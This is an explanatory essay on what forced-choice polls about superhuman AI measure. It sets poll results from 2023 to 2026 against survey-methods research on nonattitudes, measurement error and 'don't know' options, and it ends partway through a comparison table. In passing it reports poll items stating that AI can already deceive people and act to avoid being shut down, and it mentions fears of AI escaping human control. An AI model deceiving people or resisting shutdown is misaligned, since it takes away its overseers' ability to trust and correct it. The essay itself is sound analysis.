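# What forced-choice polls on advanced AI measure when respondents are ambivalent

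## What the polls on building superhuman AI ask and find

Superhuman AI, which some polls call superintelligence, is AI that clearly exceeds the best human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several companies, including OpenAI and Meta, have said they intend to build it. Since 2023, pollsters in the United States have asked the public whether anyone should build it, and in the main polls a majority has answered "no" or "not yet".

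It is less clear what those answers mean, because many of the same people also see good reasons to build superhuman AI. Many respondents express both positive and negative sentiments about AI, according to *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. The review warns that survey results depend heavily on how pollsters frame a question, whom they sample and when they ask. It also notes that almost a century of research on public opinion has produced no agreement about how to model an attitude.

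A forced-choice question requires respondents to pick one of a few fixed answers, usually two, with no middle position. Someone who is torn still has to choose one, and the published percentage does not show how close the decision was.

### The main polls

The oldest figure still in circulation comes from a poll in which 63% of respondents wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence, 16% disagreed and 21% did not know. Writers were still reporting it in early 2025, when the poll was more than a year old. *A recent poll reveals that 63% of Americans believe AI regulation should actively prevent superintelligent AI*, an article on the site multiplatform.AI, says the number came from a survey by the AI Policy Institute and the polling company YouGov that the news site Vox reported as an exclusive. Mind Matters (2023), a technology commentary site, quoted the Vox article in October 2023.

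The fieldwork was almost certainly an online survey of 1,118 voters that YouGov ran from September 2 to 6, 2023. *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, the AI Policy Institute's press release on that survey, reports other results, such as 73% support for holding AI companies liable for the harms their technology causes, but omits the 63%. Later retellings were also imprecise about the figure. Headlines referred to Americans, but the sample consisted of voters. The question was about the goal of regulation, which is narrower than whether superintelligence would be good or bad, so a person who fears the technology but distrusts regulators could reasonably have disagreed.

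A much fuller survey followed two years later. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, reported in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) that 64% of American adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette ran the survey and described it in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm surveyed 2,000 adults online, through text messages and a panel, between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Respondents chose from positions ranging from "never" to "as quickly as possible", and the firm then grouped their answers as "not bought in" (64%), "ambiguous" (16%) and "bought in" (16%).

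Bryson Gillette ran another poll, of 1,000 registered voters, in late September 2026. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Bryson Gillette defined this as AI that outdoes people at almost any task, such as research, strategy and persuasion. The poll also found that 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over such a system.

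| Poll | Fieldwork | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, with YouGov | September 2023 | 1,118 voters | Whether regulation should actively prevent superintelligence | 63% yes, 16% no, 21% don't know |
| Future of Life Institute, with Bryson Gillette | September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | How superhuman AI should be developed, with a range of positions | 64% never or not until safe (30% never), 16% ambiguous, 16% in favor |
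| Bryson Gillette, as reported by Mousicos | September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Whether companies should build superintelligent AI | 58% opposed |

The difference between 64% and 58% doesn't show that opposition fell, because the two surveys covered different populations and offered different answers. In 2025, people who wanted to wait for proof of safety could choose that answer. If the 2026 question offered only support and opposition, people with that view had to pick whichever was closer.

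The margins of error reported with such figures do not address this problem. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin on a percentage near 50 is about 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*). That gives 3.1 points for 1,000 people and 2.2 points for 2,000, the margin Bryson Gillette reported. The formula covers only chance variation in who ends up in the sample, so the margin would be the same if a fifth of the respondents had guessed.

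### What the 64% adds together

The 64% combines two different answers. In the 2025 survey, 30% of adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed, which leaves 34% who thought development should wait until the technology is safe. This second group would accept the technology if it were safe, though some of them may expect that it never will be.

Bryson Gillette accurately describes the combined group as "not bought into continued development under current conditions", but shortening that to "opposed to superhuman AI" is misleading. A different sum, also arithmetically correct, would produce a very different headline. Adding the 34% who would wait for safety to the 16% who were "bought in" gives 50% who would accept superhuman AI now or later, against 30% who never would.

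The condition is also imprecise. In Bryson Gillette's summary, development could go ahead after "confirming it can be controlled and made safe". The Future of Life Institute wrote of proof in its list of highlights and of scientific agreement further down the same page. These standards differ, and a respondent who would accept a government safety test may not have meant to demand a scientific consensus.

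The survey asked a parallel question about "expert-level AI", meaning autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. On that question, 17% chose "never" and 40% chose to wait for safety. For superhuman AI, the "never" share was 13 points higher and the share choosing to wait was 6 points lower. This suggests that at least some respondents paid attention to what they had read about each technology.

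Before asking about superhuman AI, Bryson Gillette showed respondents a description of its abilities, such as making scientific discoveries far beyond human researchers, outmaneuvering human organizations, and designing even better AI systems. The pollster also told them that many AI researchers believe the transition from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. Respondents then read that proponents argue superhuman AI would provide "enormous benefits" and that critics warn of "extreme risks". They also rated reasons for and against development. If the questionnaire followed the order of the published results, they did so before giving their overall position.

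The description presents both sides, but it also told many people things they probably did not know. In an undated poll by the research firm Public First, 44% of Americans said they had not known that leading AI labs were trying to create a superintelligence, and 23% thought that trying was a good idea. The 64% is the view of people who had just read a short briefing, which makes them less likely to have misunderstood the subject. However, a survey with a different description might have produced a different number.

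Bryson Gillette scored respondents on how well they could identify what current AI systems can do. Among high scorers, 72% were "not bought in" to superhuman AI, compared with 64% of moderate scorers and 49% of low scorers. These results don't clearly show that informed people are more opposed, because people who were already worried about AI had a better chance of scoring well. The test included items on whether AI can deceive humans and whether it can act to avoid being shut down, and the correct answer to both was that it already can. Self-reported knowledge showed the opposite pattern, with those who were "not bought in" more likely than adults overall to report having no knowledge of AI or only a basic understanding.

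The survey also asked about several approaches to advanced AI one at a time. The Future of Life Institute reported 73% support for "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% support for an "immediate pause" until the technology is proven safe. (This 64% comes from a separate question and matches the earlier 64% by coincidence.) Since 73 and 64 sum to 137, at least 37% of respondents must have supported both. The two positions are compatible if the pause comes first and slow development follows. But a legislator choosing between a bill to halt development and one to regulate it would learn little from either percentage about which bill these respondents prefer.

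### Slowing AI and stopping it

Polls about AI in general find milder views. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, 2026, was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The poll found some optimism, including about scientific advances, but more pessimism. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

The CBS News result does not contradict the polls on superhuman AI. A person can want medical AI to continue at a slower pace and also want nobody to build a system that outperforms humans at nearly everything. But the result does show why the available answers matter. Slowing down is a natural choice for someone who wants the benefits of a technology and fears its dangers, and respondents can't choose it when the only options are support and opposition.

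*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Someone who answered "too fast" might want a few more months of testing or might want development to end. The respondents also had several goals at once. About 8 in 10 considered it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, most considered growing the economy highly important, and about half said the same of promoting technological innovation.

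The preference for slowing over stopping dates back to at least 2023. AI Impacts reviewed about 28 surveys from that year in *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) and concluded that most people supported a pause on some AI development but not a ban on AI.

### Who uses the numbers

Dreksler and colleagues list several groups that can use research on public opinion about AI: developers making product decisions, civil society groups planning advocacy, policymakers writing rules and media organizations covering AI. Advocacy groups have also commissioned or published much of the polling on superhuman AI.

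In 2023, the AI Policy Institute described its mission as channeling how Americans feel about AI in order to "pressure lawmakers to take action", and it argued that the field needed an organization that would both measure and shape public opinion. The Future of Life Institute called the public's preference for strong, independent oversight in its survey a "clear mandate" for policymakers and industry leaders. In Britain, ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) cites a YouGov poll, in which 73% favored halting the quick development of superintelligence, to support the campaign group's proposals for a licensing regime and a stronger regulator.

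A poll's sponsor influences which questions the pollster asks and which results reach the headline. Wording can matter a great deal. *The AI Safety Majority*, the AI Policy Institute's paper on a June 2026 poll, reports that support for oversight of AI ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the framing. But a sponsor's interest does not make a result wrong. YouGov also polls for clients with no stake in AI policy, and surveys by news organizations have found widespread concern too.

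By September 2026 polls had become part of a legislative campaign. That month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. On September 10 the progressive news site Common Dreams ran the headline *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause, Ban on Superintelligence* (2026). According to the headline, the bill combines a pause on AI development with a ban on superintelligence. Support for the whole bill does not show whether a voter wanted both measures or wanted one enough to accept the other. Some weeks later, Mousicos presented Bryson Gillette's 58% as a sign that fears about AI could influence the midterm elections.

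These uses require more than an accurate count of answers. Calling a percentage a mandate assumes that the respondents it counts hold a position and would still hold it after hearing the opposing arguments.

### Four people who give the same answer

Suppose that four people all tell a pollster that they oppose building superhuman AI.

Ruth's father has Alzheimer's disease, and she badly wants the cure a superhuman AI might find. She also thinks the AI could escape human control and kill a great many people. Ruth is ambivalent, meaning she has strong positive and strong negative evaluations of the same thing at the same time.

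Dale has read about superhuman AI and expects it to do him little good and little harm. He is indifferent, meaning his positive and negative evaluations are both weak. He picked "oppose" because the poll required him to choose an answer.

Joyce would support building superhuman AI if engineers could reliably control it and oppose it otherwise, but she does not know whether they could. Her uncertainty is a lack of facts, so good evidence about control would settle the question for her. The same evidence might not settle it for Ruth, who could also fear what a controllable system would do to her job or to the balance of power between countries.

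Curtis had never thought about building superhuman AI before the pollster raised it. He chose "oppose" because it sounded like the more careful answer. His answer is a nonattitude, a survey answer from someone who has no prior opinion on the subject.

All four add equally to the percentage opposed. Changing the answer options would separate some of them. A "don't know" option suits Curtis and perhaps Joyce, but not Ruth, who knows what she thinks about each side. "Not until proven safe" is almost exactly Joyce's view. A middle option such as "neither support nor oppose" could attract both Ruth and Dale, although one cares intensely about the outcome and the other hardly cares.

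A pollster who sees only the word "oppose" cannot tell how many respondents resemble each of these people. Survey researchers have developed three accounts of what such answers record. In the first, many answers record no attitude, because respondents without a prior opinion make one up on the spot. In the second, the answers record real and lasting preferences, but survey questions measure them with error. In the third, an answer records the balance of a person's considerations, meaning whichever reasons, facts and feelings for and against come to mind when the pollster asks.

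## The view that many answers reflect no attitude at all

Curtis had never thought about superhuman AI until a pollster raised it. In a 1964 essay, the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many people, like Curtis, have formed no opinion on a public issue before a pollster asks about it, even when politicians have fought over the issue for years.

### Converse's panel

Converse used a panel survey, which interviews the same people more than once. The University of Michigan's Survey Research Center interviewed its panel in 1956, 1958 and 1960 and repeated questions on subjects such as school desegregation, foreign aid and public housing. People who hold views on these subjects should mostly give the same answers two years later. But on a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected from coin tosses.

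In *Nonattitudes*, a review of the early research, Tom W. Smith (1981) puts the correlations between people's answers in survey waves two years apart at 0.3 to 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that earlier answers predicted later ones perfectly, and 0 would mean that they didn't help predict them.

Converse rejected the explanation that correlations were low because many people had changed their minds. The totals on each side barely moved, so people switching in one direction would have had to offset those switching in the other almost exactly. Gradual changes of mind should also make the correlation fall as the interval between interviews grows. If the correlation were 0.3 over each two-year step, and each step depended only on where the previous one ended, the correlation over four years would be 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. Converse found that the four-year correlations were typically as high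 as the two-year ones.

He proposed a model in which a minority of respondents held fixed views and everyone else answered at random each time. A random answer from 1956 doesn't help predict the answer in either 1958 or 1960, which is why the correlation doesn't weaken over the longer interval.

Converse tested the model on a question about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. If the model is right, anyone who changed sides between 1956 and 1958 was guessing, so their 1958 and 1960 answers should be uncorrelated. Those who stayed on the same side would be a mix of people with firm views and guessers who had repeated themselves by luck, and the predicted correlation for them was 0.47. The actual correlations were 0.004 for those who changed sides and 0.49 for those who didn't. The model fitted other questions less well, and Converse supposed that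 a small third group had really changed their minds on those.

One objection is that the questions were badly written. Converse replied that people who had brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in their interviews answered the standard questions on it much more consistently, though a hopelessly vague question should have confused them too. His comparison with politicians was weaker because, as Smith points out, Converse had no panel of American politicians and inferred that their answers were stable from how well they fitted together, and the politicians had often answered different questions.

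Converse estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate held a real opinion on the power and housing question. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* (Pierce and Rose, 1974) describes the general thesis as the claim that only 20 to 30% of Americans have true attitudes on policy, and rejects it. Christopher Achen also rejected it in a 1975 reanalysis of the same panel, in which he blamed the questions.

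### What the model implies for a poll

Suppose 24% of people firmly oppose companies building superhuman AI, 6% firmly support it, and the other 70% toss a coin whenever a pollster asks.

| Group | Share of sample | "Oppose" in first poll | "Oppose" in second poll | Change sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly opposed | 24% | 24% | 24% | 0% |
| Firmly in favor | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tossing a coin | 70% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
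| Total | 100% | 59% | 59% | 35% |

The pollster would report that 59% were opposed, close to the 58% that Bryson Gillette found in September 2026, although only 24% really held that view. In a second poll of the same people, 35% would change sides, half in each direction, so the total opposed would stay at about 59% and look like settled public opinion. The other 65% would give the same answer twice, which matches Converse's 13 in 20, but more than half of them would do so by chance. The correlation between the two polls would be about 0.28 whether they were a month or ten years apart.

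If a share *f* of people have firm views, a fraction *p* of those are opposed, and everyone else guesses evenly between the two answers, the poll shows *fp* + (1 − *f*)/2 opposed. Guessing therefore pulls results towards 50%. When only 30% have firm views, reported opposition must lie between 35% and 65%.

The same arithmetic limits how many respondents to an actual poll could have been guessing. People who guess split evenly between the two answers, so there can't be more than twice as many of them as there are people on the smaller side. The September 2023 YouGov poll split 63% to 16%, so at most 32% of the sample could have been guessing, which leaves at least 47% with a real leaning towards "yes". Even if none of the 21% who answered "don't know" had a view, at most 53% of the sample lacked one, which is a large group but well short of 70%.

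In a note to his essay, Converse conceded that someone who found an issue meaningful, but whose reasons for and against were exactly balanced, would switch sides at random, just as someone with no opinion would. Ruth, who wants a cure for her father and fears a catastrophe, could be such a person.

Converse thought it implausible that people gave random answers about power and housing because they were torn. The public would have had to consist only of people with no doubts and people in perfect conflict, with nobody leaning 60–40 or 80–20. He also expected a slight change in wording to tip torn people towards one side, while people with no opinion would keep answering at random. Superhuman AI is more likely to cause inner conflict than public housing, so his reason for dismissing this explanation is weaker for polls on AI.

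### Opinions on laws that do not exist

Converse inferred from the panel's unstable answers that opinions were missing. A more direct method is to ask about something on which nobody can have an opinion. In an experiment published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people in the Cincinnati area about repealing the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which the researchers had invented. According to Smith, 33% took a side. Bishop called such answers "pseudo-opinions". The University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019), a notice of a magazine story about a different project, connects them with social pressure in polling.

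Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found much the same with two real laws that hardly anyone had heard of, an agricultural trade act and a monetary control act. Between 26% and 31% of a national sample gave an opinion on them. *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) also found that a significant minority of the British public would evaluate policy issues that did not exist.

These experiments show that some respondents will make up an answer, but in the American studies about two-thirds declined to. The proportion who make one up could be lower on a subject that people have heard of, because more of them will have a view. It could also be higher, because it is more embarrassing to admit having no opinion about AI than about an obscure trade law.

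The made-up answers were often not random. According to Smith, many people seem to have supported the monetary control act because they favored curbing inflation and assumed from the act's name that it would do so. The act dealt with bank regulation, so their answers reflected a real attitude to inflation but no attitude to the act.

Smith expected answers of this kind to be fairly consistent over time, which Converse's model does not allow for. Curtis's answer may be one of them. If he is careful, he will probably choose "oppose" again next year. A legislator would learn that Curtis is cautious, but not what he thinks of any particular bill on superhuman AI.

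People also give opinions on real issues without knowing basic facts about them. In a Gallup poll from the 1970s that Smith cites, 96% had an opinion on the importance of a balanced federal budget, but 25% did not know whether the budget was balanced and 8% wrongly thought it was. Smith warns against treating ignorance as proof of a nonattitude. A free-market conservative can oppose a higher minimum wage without knowing the current rate. Someone who doesn't know which companies are working on superhuman AI can likewise oppose it because they believe nobody should build a machine more capable than people.

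### What a "don't know" option removes

Pollsters can reduce the number of made-up answers by offering an explicit "don't know" option. Schuman and Presser found that this typically raised the share choosing "don't know" by 20 to 25 percentage points. When interviewers offered "no opinion" before asking about the invented or obscure acts, the share taking a side fell from about a third to about a tenth.

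Jon Krosnick and colleagues argued in 2002 that offering a "don't know" option removes people who have opinions as well as people who would have guessed. Working out an answer takes effort, and "don't know" lets a respondent avoid it. Survey researchers call this satisficing, or settling for an answer that is good enough to get through the interview. In face-to-face and telephone surveys from around 1990, Krosnick and colleagues found that offering the option did not improve the quality of the remaining answers, which it should have done if it had mainly removed guessers. Many polling organizations now leave the option out.

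Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested that advice in an online experiment with 4,810 Americans in late 2022. Everyone could skip questions, and a randomly chosen half also saw a "don't know" option on eight policy questions. Respondents without the option skipped 10 of 19,240 questions, or 0.05%. Those with it chose "don't know" or skipped 15% of the time, so permission to skip is a poor substitute for a visible "don't know" option.

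The "don't know" option drew 38.5% of respondents on the estate tax and 20% on capital gains tax, but only about 6 to 13% on the other six subjects, which included abortion, border security and the minimum wage. One participant who chose "don't know" on the estate tax was later asked the same question without that option, and wrote to the researchers that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

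For the public as a whole, Krosnick and colleagues were mostly right about the balance of opinion. Among people who took a side, offering "don't know" moved the average result by only about one percentage point, a difference that could have been due to chance. When the option was missing, the people who would have chosen it did not split 50–50 in large enough numbers to distort the totals.

Without a "don't know" option, respondents who knew little about politics, meaning they could answer at most one of five factual questions, split almost evenly on the estate tax, as they would if they were guessing. With the option, only 39% of those who took a side wanted to keep the tax. The best-informed respondents' views hardly changed. But on three of the eight subjects, including vaccine mandates, poorly informed people's answers did not move in the way that guessing would predict.

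A "don't know" option also affects whether a poll finds a majority. Average support for the eight policies fell from 67.3% to 58.8% when the option was available, because fewer people took a side. On the estate tax, the majority for repeal disappeared and "don't know" became the most common answer. If a poll without the option finds that most Americans oppose superhuman AI, that majority could also disappear if "don't know" were offered.

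Some people who answer "don't know" are torn, so the number of these answers isn't an accurate count of people without opinions. Smith reports that in the 1956 election survey, about 34% of the responses that took no side were "not sure, it depends" and about 60% were "no opinion". In a survey on wind energy, interviewers judged that 45% of the "don't know" answers came from ambivalent people. Ruth and Curtis could both be counted as "don't know", just as they could both be counted as opponents.

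### "Not sure" in polls on AI

People seem likely to have nonattitudes about superhuman AI. Converse found that answers were least stable on matters remote from daily life, and nobody has yet used a superhuman AI or had to vote on one. Many Americans in the Public First poll had not known that leading labs were trying to create one.

The Pew Research Center often includes "not sure" as an option in its questions about AI. Eileen Yam, who directs its research on science and society, told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that AI isn't at the front of most people's minds, so Pew asks about broad attitudes, avoids technical terms and lets respondents say they haven't decided. On some questions, the percentage who choose "not sure" is in the high teens to low twenties. It was 33% when Pew asked respondents whether AI would benefit or harm them personally, and Yam compared this group to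 undecided voters.

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% were not sure.

These figures are hard to explain if most people were guessing. Elkjær and Wlezien's participants readily admitted to having no view on the estate tax, so a "not sure" rate of only 16% suggests that people are more familiar with AI. The 2% who chose "too slowly" are stronger evidence. People choosing at random among three answers would pick each one equally often, so at most about 6% of Pew's respondents could have been doing so. Adding the 16% who were not sure gives 22%, far below Converse's majority.

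A defender of the nonattitude view has two good replies. One is that people without an opinion may not guess evenly, as the monetary control act showed. Yam was struck by how many people mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey* when they explained in their own words why AI is risky. Films like these could give someone who has never considered AI policy a ready reason to choose the worried answer. Such a person would not feel unsure or choose "not sure".

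The other reply is that Pew asked about AI in general. Pew found that 95% of adults have heard or read at least a little about AI, and many use it. Superhuman AI is a separate and much less familiar subject, and a person can have a firm opinion about chatbots without having one about superhuman AI.

Pew's results are therefore strong evidence against the coin-tossing version of the view, at least for AI in general. But they are consistent with a weaker version, in which many people have no opinion on superhuman AI and answer out of a general caution about technology.

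### What the view predicts for AI polls

If most respondents choose their answers at random, pollsters who question the same people again should find that many have switched sides while the totals have barely changed. About as many should have switched after a month as after a year. Switching should also be rare among people who follow AI closely or care a great deal about it, and common among everyone else.

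The weaker version predicts steadier answers, because a cautious person stays cautious, but it also predicts that these answers depend heavily on cues in the question. Words such as "safe" or "superhuman" should sway people who have nothing else to go on, and many more of these people should choose a visible "no opinion" option when asked about superhuman AI than when asked about AI in general. Their answers should also be poor predictors of which bill they would support or how they would vote.

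Both versions imply that real ambivalence is rarer than it appears. When respondents agree with strong arguments for building superhuman AI and then with strong arguments against it, a defender of the nonattitude view would suspect acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. If they are right, the people who agree with both sets of arguments should mostly be those who have thought least about AI, and they should be unable to explain either side in their own words.

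## The view that the answers are real preferences measured with error

Suppose Joyce would support building superhuman AI if engineers could reliably control it. A pollster asks her twice, a year apart, whether companies should build it, and the question doesn't mention control. The first time, she pictures a system without safeguards and answers "no". The second time, she assumes that nobody would release a system they couldn't control, and she answers "yes". Converse's model would classify her as having no opinion, but she hasn't changed her mind. Her answers differ because the question didn't say whether engineers could control the system, and she made a different assumption each time.

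Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, argued that vague questions, rather than failings in the respondents, caused nearly all the inconsistency in Converse's panel. Several other political scientists reached similar conclusions. Zaller and Feldman (1992) summarize their shared view as a belief that people have stable "true attitudes" beneath their fluctuating answers.

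### A true position plus random error

In Achen's model, a person's answer is the sum of a true position *T* and a random error *e*. If *T* stays the same, the answers in two interviews are:

*x*₁ = *T* + *e*₁ and *x*₂ = *T* + *e*₂

The errors average zero, and they are unrelated to each other and to the person's true position. The variance of the answers, which measures how much they differ across people, is then Var(*T*) + Var(*e*). The two answers have only *T* in common, so their covariance is Var(*T*). Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between the interviews:

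*r* = Var(*T*) / (Var(*T*) + Var(*e*))

A question's reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects lasting differences between people rather than noise. If the same people answered a question twice and their answers had a correlation of 0.4, that would mean 60% of the variation was noise, not that 60% of people had no opinion.

If some true positions change between interviews, the correlation between answers in the two interviews is the question's reliability multiplied by the stability of the true positions (the correlation between true positions at the two times). If the answers correlate at 0.4 and the question's reliability is 0.5, the implied stability is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Dividing by reliability always raises the estimate of stability, and raises it most for the least reliable questions.

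It takes three interviews to work out how much of the inconsistency is error and how much is real change. In the simplest version of the calculation, which the sociologist David Heise published in 1969, the reliability equals *r*₁₂ × *r*₂₃ / *r*₁₃, where *r*₁₃ is the correlation between the first and third interviews. Achen's equations rest on somewhat different assumptions but have the same purpose. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 over each two-year step and also 0.3 over the full four years, roughly the pattern Converse found. The reliability is then 0.3 × 0.3 / 0.3 = 0.3, and the stability is 0.3/0.3 = 1. Converse took the lack of decline over time as a sign that people were guessing. In this model, the same correlations imply that nobody's true position changed in four years and that the questions measured it very poorly.

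Achen had independent reasons to blame the questions. Converse had noted that he had to revise them for members of Congress, who found the simple wording hard to answer. Achen also found that the amount of noise differed only slightly among respondents. If it came from people who knew or cared little about politics, their answers should have contained much more of it. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, did not seem to explain the results either. Answers to the two civil rights questions were among the most closely related, even though respondents had to agree with one statement and disagree with the other to give liberal answers to both.

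The model fits a forced-choice question less well. Achen acknowledged that people at the end of a scale can only err towards the middle, which breaks the assumption that errors are unrelated to true positions. He expected this to matter little with five answer categories, and his results barely changed when he merged them into three. With only two answers, everybody is at an end of the scale. If 70% of people truly oppose building superhuman AI, and 15% of the people on each side give the wrong answer by accident, the poll will understate the majority, showing 64% opposed (0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.15).

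Two-answer questions may also be noisier. In *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, Alwin and Krosnick estimated the reliability of 96 attitude questions from five American studies that interviewed people three times. Questions with more response options tended to be more reliable.

### Averaging many questions

If the questions are at fault, asking several on the same subject and averaging the answers should help. Averaging *k* questions leaves the variance of the true positions unchanged and divides the variance of the errors by *k*, provided that the questions measure the same attitude and their errors are independent. For questions that each have reliability *ρ*, the reliability of the average is:

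*kρ* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Under the Spearman-Brown formula, if one question has a reliability of 0.40, the average of five has a reliability of 0.77 (2.0/2.6), and the average of ten has 0.87 (4.0/4.6). Most of the gain comes from the first few questions.

In 2008, Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder applied this idea to American election surveys. One of their scales combined 25 economic questions that the American National Election Study had asked the same people in 1992 and 1996. They concluded that stable opinions on broad areas of policy were widespread. They also found that averaged answers were only a little steadier among people who knew a lot about politics than among people who knew little. The correlations for the two groups differed by an average of 0.15.

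Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) give the main reply in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*. They reanalyzed the same 25 questions and split the respondents into fifths by general political knowledge. The table compares the correlations they found between 1992 and 1996 with those the Spearman-Brown formula predicts from the correlation for a single question.

| Political knowledge | 1 question | 5 questions | 10 questions | 25 questions |
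|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth, found | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Lowest fifth, predicted | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Highest fifth, found | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Highest fifth, predicted | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

Some shortfall is unsurprising, because the 25 economic questions don't all measure exactly the same attitude. But the shortfall is much larger for the least informed people. If they had held steady views and merely struggled with the questions, averaging their 25 answers should have produced steadier scores.

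Freeder and colleagues found a larger divide when they compared respondents by whether they knew where the parties or candidates stood. They averaged each person's answers to four economic questions and made six comparisons between waves of American and British panel surveys. The correlation between waves was 0.82 among people who placed the parties or candidates correctly on all four issues and 0.34 among people who got all four wrong. On most issues, even people who knew the positions gave unstable answers if they disagreed with their own side. Vague wording is an unlikely explanation for that, since these people understood the issue well enough to place the parties on it. Freeder and colleagues concluded that only 20 to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

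They also pointed out that averaging reduces random noise from any source. If Ruth is thinking mostly about her hope for a cure one day and her fear of a catastrophe another, her answers will vary even when the question is clear. Averaging would smooth out that variation too, so more stable answers do not prove that the question was at fault. Achen's correction has the same weakness, because it treats all short-term randomness as error.

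The results on party positions are hard to apply to AI. Few people can have learned a party line on superhuman AI, because Democrats and Republicans barely differ on it. In the June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, 84% of one party and 83% of the other agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. Most people may therefore have nothing to keep their views stable. But Freeder and colleagues also found moderately stable views on abortion and school busing among people who did not know the parties' positions. It is still unclear whether superhuman AI is more like abortion or more like a technical question of economic policy.

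The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides some direct evidence on the reliability of questions about AI in general. The center surveyed 1,241 people in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. The correlation between their two answers was 0.64 on whether AI's impact on the United States would be positive or negative, and 0.55 on whether they supported new data centers in their area. Both figures are above the 0.3 to 0.5 in Converse's panel, though the shorter interval of about four months probably raised them. Opposition to the data centers rose from 49% to 61%, so some people really changed their minds, and 0.55 probably understates the reliability of that question.

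If Achen's account holds for superhuman AI, answers should be much steadier when the question clearly specifies what companies are building and what controls would apply. Answers should also become steadier among people who pay little attention to AI, because they would have the same problem as Joyce.

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Policymakers usually need to know what the public thinks rather than what any one respondent thinks. In *The Rational Public* (1992), the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argued that collective opinion can be steady and meaningful even when individual answers are noisy. Some people's errors push the result up and others' push it down, so in a large sample they nearly cancel.

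Suppose people rate superhuman AI from 0 to 100, and each rating contains a random error with a standard deviation of 30 points. One person's rating is then almost useless. But the average error has a standard deviation of only about 1 point among 1,000 people (30/√1,000) and 0.3 points among 10,000.

The argument holds only if the errors are independent and average zero. An error that pushes everyone the same way doesn't cancel out. Suppose 48% of the public truly oppose a policy, and a slanted question moves another 8% from support to opposition. The poll's expected result is then 56% opposed, however many people the pollster interviews.

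| Sample size | True opposition | Expected poll result | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 48% | 56% | ±3.1 points |
| 10,000 | 48% | 56% | ±1.0 point |
| 1,000,000 | 48% | 56% | ±0.1 points |

Larger samples make the pollster more confident of a majority that does not exist. With 1,000,000 respondents, the pollster would be almost certain of it.

Totals can also hide real changes that offset each other. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that in both 2023 and 2026, 52% of Americans told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI. Over those three years, the share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

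A question's wording can slant all the answers in one survey without slanting those in the next, because another pollster will have chosen different words. Comparing surveys by different organizations can therefore reduce the error from wording, much as a large sample reduces the error from individual mistakes.

### Five surveys with different wording

The best evidence of this kind on AI comes from *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, an article by Max Roser published in November 2026 by the website Our World in Data. Roser compared five surveys of American adults from 2026, all of which recruited people at random and published their full wording. He left out polls that used opt-in panels, which anyone can join and which can give badly wrong results. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew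 put the same question to its randomly recruited panel.

Pew Research Center (2026) asked how the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel. It varied the order of the two one-sided answers but always listed the middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", last. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports on a survey with Bentley University that asked whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, and offered no middle answer. Annenberg asked about AI's impact on the country over the next 10 years. Ipsos, polling for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, asked whether AI was good or bad for society.

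| Survey | Sample | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, as reported by McClain and Park | 3,488 | 52% more concerned | 37% equally concerned and excited | 9% more excited |
| Gallup | 3,270 | 39% more harm | 52% equal harm and good | 9% more good |
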